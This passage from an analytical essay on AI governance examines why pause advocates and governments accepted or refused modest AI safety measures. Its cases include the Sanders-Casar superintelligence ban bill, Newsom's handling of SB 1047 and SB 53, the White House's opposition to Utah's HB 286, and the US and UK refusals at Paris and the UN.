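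FLI supported SB 1047 and grades companies on their safety practices. In October 2025 it began collecting signatures for a ban on superintelligence that would last until the public wants superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. MIRI announced in 2024 that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. Its researchers also recommend that governments first build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt AI development later. For someone who wants a halt, building the off switch is a modest step that makes a halt easier.

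| Person or group | Modest measure | Response | Called it an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos | Responsible scaling policies | Opposed them as companies presented them | Nearly |
| Yudkowsky | Six-month pause | Declined to sign | Yes |
| Gebru and her co-authors | Six-month pause | Declined to sign | Only other parts of the letter |
| ControlAI | Government endorsement of scaling policies | Opposed it | No |
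| PauseAI | Google's promise to publish safety information | Campaigned for Google to keep it | Implicitly |
| Future of Life Institute | SB 1047 | Supported it while asking for more | Yes |

People who want to halt AI development have mostly accepted small steps that bind companies or make a halt easier. They most sharply opposed a measure that left companies in charge and had a reassuring name.

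### A bill to ban superintelligence

By 2026 pause advocates had the concrete proposal that Hubinger had said they lacked. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it was unlikely to pass Congress.

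The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. So a public body would decide when companies had met the condition for ending the pause. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The ban would cover any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). That could arguably include models already on sale. On the day Sanders raised the idea, OpenAI's president said its newest model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A company could therefore oppose the bill solely because of its immediate effects.

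The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as saying they would stop or pause if their models became too dangerous to handle, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to it. Sanders thus argued for a strict law partly by citing the kind of weak commitments that Campos feared would replace such laws. Voluntary promises may help campaigners most when companies visibly fail to keep them, but relying on that is risky.

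Sanders and Casar described their bill as a starting point, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), though Sanders can sound as if he would reject anything smaller. When he introduced the bill, he compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where a driver has to brake and not just "ease up on the gas pedal" (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, 2026).

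Some allies of pause advocates are already proposing smaller steps. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate bill against models that can improve themselves, which would apply until federal safeguards are in place. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, proposes a ban together with an independent safety agency and a duty to report breaches.

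The ban's supporters will face a harder test if the new Congress votes on a version of the FRONTIER Act that lets states go further. They would have to vote for or against binding audits that let companies keep building. Sanders and Casar could vote yes and keep asking for a ban. If they voted no, they would need to explain why they expected the audits to make a ban less likely.

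## Governments that turned down modest AI rules

Governors, legislatures and national governments can block a measure themselves, whereas companies and campaigners usually have to persuade someone else to do it. Government refusals should therefore match the models best. They also tend to be better documented, because officials often have to explain them in writing.

### Newsom's veto and his later signature

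On 29 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols and audits for very expensive AI models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a version of the complacency effect, in which people relax about a danger that the law doesn't cover.

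If the worry about false security had decided the matter, Newsom should have had the same objection to SB 53, the narrower law he signed exactly a year later. SB 53 also applies only to frontier developers, and it requires less of them. But *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) doesn't mention false security. Newsom wrote that the law would let Californians have "greater confidence" that companies develop frontier models responsibly. A law presented as doing less might also reassure people less, but Newsom praised this one for building public trust in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

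Newsom's other objections to SB 1047 explain the two decisions better. He thought the bill could hold back innovation in a state that was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also objected that it lacked a basis in evidence and applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. SB 53 dropped the most demanding duties and drew on a report he commissioned from AI experts after the veto. It also requires a state department to recommend updates every year, which partly addresses his complaint that rules have to keep pace with the technology.

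Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", particularly if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with the bill's author that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom refused the larger measure and accepted the smaller one, which is the opposite of holding out. He may have been waiting for information. Suppose a governor thinks a bill has an even chance of benefiting the state by 6 and an even chance of harming it by 4. He considers it an improvement because its average value is 1. If a report will show within a year whether the bill is good, and waiting loses a tenth of the benefit, he can veto it now and sign it later only if it is good. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 = 2.7 on average, compared with 1 for signing now, so he should veto it.

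This calculation assumes that a bad law is hard to repair and that the legislature will send the bill again. A governor could make it without having an opponent or a distant goal in mind, so a veto of this kind would be based on later outcomes but not on a conflict over long-run aims. However, Newsom never said that SB 1047 was better than no law, and his worry about innovation is enough to explain the veto.

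### What the White House disliked about Utah's bill

Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, closely followed California's SB 53. According to the advocacy group Better Utah's bill tracker, large developers would have had 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the danger was imminent. Fines would have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, which is critical of the White House, notes that the bill also accommodated federal incident-reporting rules. The bill's main addition to SB 53 was a duty to publish plans for protecting children who use chatbots.

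A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January 2026. The bill's record shows that it never left the House, although some news reports later said it died in the state Senate. According to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286*, the House "circled" the bill (postponed a vote on it) on 5 February and killed it on 6 March by striking the enacting clause.

The White House letter came on 12 February, a week after the House had set the bill aside. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) puts the letter first, which the dates contradict. But White House officials may have intervened before sending it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 February that they had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, an advocate for the bill,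 blamed the letter for killing it. The letter can't have caused the first delay, but it may have kept the House from returning to the bill.

In a one-sentence letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), White House officials called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda", without naming any duty they disliked. A source told Axios that the White House had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. Someone who thought the fines too high or the deadlines too short would normally ask to change them. Refusing to negotiate suggests that the White House objected to any state regulating frontier developers.

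Tennessee and Nebraska, two other Republican states, provide better evidence. Their bills had also begun as transparency measures like California's, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in April. After White House officials contacted lawmakers in both states, the sponsors narrowed the bills to chatbots. Senator Ken Yager of Tennessee said he had amended his bill at the White House's suggestion, and that it no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer". In Utah, Fiefia's separate bill on companion chatbots passed the House while HB 286 stalled there, as Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*. So the White House could tolerate some state duties on AI companies, provided they applied to products and not to model development.

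The White House's federal proposals show that it disliked HB 286's duties too. In March, it asked Congress in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for a light national standard and no new federal body to write AI rules, so it was not offering to impose those duties itself. By September it was willing to sponsor an accord that included outside auditors, but the accord was unenforceable.

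The White House may also have had a strategic reason to stop a fairly harmless bill. It was about to ask Congress to override state AI laws, and each new state law would be one more that stayed in force if Congress did not act. A Utah law would have been especially awkward because it would have given the state's Republican members of Congress a home-state law to defend. Officials came closest to giving this reason when they complained about a "patchwork". Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said the first step was "one national framework", according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

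The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had cited national security concerns, but he didn't elaborate, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that this was the real motive. He pointed out that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had pushed to loosen controls on chip exports to China.

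Utah's legislators may have had different motives from the White House's. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about a state using its laws to tell the federal government what to do on national security. Some of his members may just have wanted to avoid a fight with a president of their own party, or to protect the state's share of federal broadband money. A legislator who liked the bill but shelved it for those reasons would be giving up an improvement because of an outside threat, not because of where the bill might lead.

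Keith reports that Fiefia, who won a state Senate seat this year, plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. If Congress first passed a federal minimum standard with the same duties, companies would have to carry them out anyway. If the White House still opposed an identical Utah law, the burden of the duties would be an unlikely reason, and the dispute would more likely be over who gets to enforce them.

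### The Paris declaration

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, 60 national governments, including China's, signed a declaration calling for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

The British government came unusually close to meeting the first condition. Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the UK "agreed with much of the Leaders' Declaration", but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with.

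British officials complained that the declaration offered too little on governance. They didn't say they feared an institution that might grow out of it. The prime minister's office also said the text didn't reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. "Security" suggests the government wanted a stronger text, but "opportunity" suggests it wanted one friendlier to business. The spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. To hold out for a better declaration, Britain would also have needed some prospect of getting one, and nobody seems to have offered that.

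The US government gave no official reason, the Law Gazette reported. Vice President JD Vance warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" in his speech at the summit. He also warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian states for cheap technology, which he compared to "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. These objections to strict regulation and Chinese influence don't suggest that he liked the declaration but feared what would follow.

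A declaration like this is a poor test of the models because it does so little. If a government gains almost nothing by signing, then a slight dislike of the wording, a wish to please an ally or a remote worry about future regulation is enough to justify refusing. Signing has no compliance costs, which rules out the most ordinary explanation for refusing but none of the diplomatic ones.

### Central authority at the United Nations

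In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on its governance. The panel would summarise evidence and had no power to regulate. A month later, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

This is the clearest case of a government objecting to an institution. It also fits the slippery slope explanation, since neither the panel nor the dialogue involved central control, but a government could fear that they would lead to it. Kratsios also objected to the content. He called a fixation on existential risk an obstacle to progress, so he would probably have seen little benefit in a body that drew attention to such risks.

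The US government supported at least one international use of AI for safety. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. The administration may have favored this effort because the US would lead it.

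In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which offers a useful comparison with the refusals. If rivalry with China had ruled out cooperation, the United States would have been expected to refuse this agreement in particular. But a dialogue between two governments gives no outside body authority over either, and either can leave.

The White House accord has the same feature, since the administration gave up no authority to states or international bodies. Both arrangements also demand very little, which could explain their acceptance just as well. An enforceable agreement between Washington and Beijing would help tell these explanations apart, because a government that objects only to outside authority might accept one, while a government that objects to binding rules would not.

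### How governments' motives differ from companies'

Applying the four conditions to each refusal gives these results:

| Refusal | Called the measure an improvement? | Opposed it? | Gave a reason about later outcomes? | Are other motives insufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom, SB 1047 | No, shared its aims | Yes | Partly | No |
| White House, HB 286 | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| United Kingdom, Paris declaration | Nearly, agreed with much of it | Declined to sign | No | Unclear |
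| United States, Paris declaration | No | Declined to sign | Partly | Unclear |
| United States, UN governance | No | Spoke against central control | Yes | Unclear |

When a government opposes an AI safety law, the direct risk to it is a loss of authority. Unlike a company, it usually wouldn't have to carry out the law's duties, though it may worry about the companies that pay it taxes. The White House wanted to keep states out of AI development, while Newsom insisted that California had a role in it. Two governments can therefore agree on every duty in a bill and still fight over who has authority, and weakening the duties won't settle that fight.

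A government may refuse a measure that benefits it if a rival state would gain more, because the rival could later turn that gain into military power, as in Fearon's model. Companies also worry about their rivals' gains, but a law that binds them all equally can remove that worry, whereas no authority can reliably impose such a law on two great powers.

Governments also have to think about who will hold office next, though none of them gave this as a reason for refusing. A declaration does little to bind a successor. The Biden administration signed one on AI risks at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as did Britain and China, but the Trump administration turned down the Paris one 15 months later. A statute lasts longer, which can make it more attractive to a government that expects to lose power. The next president can revoke an executive order against state AI laws, so an administration that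 wants those limits to last has good reason to seek them from Congress. Newsom left his successors more room by asking the legislature, when he signed SB 53, to align it with any federal standards that were at least as protective.
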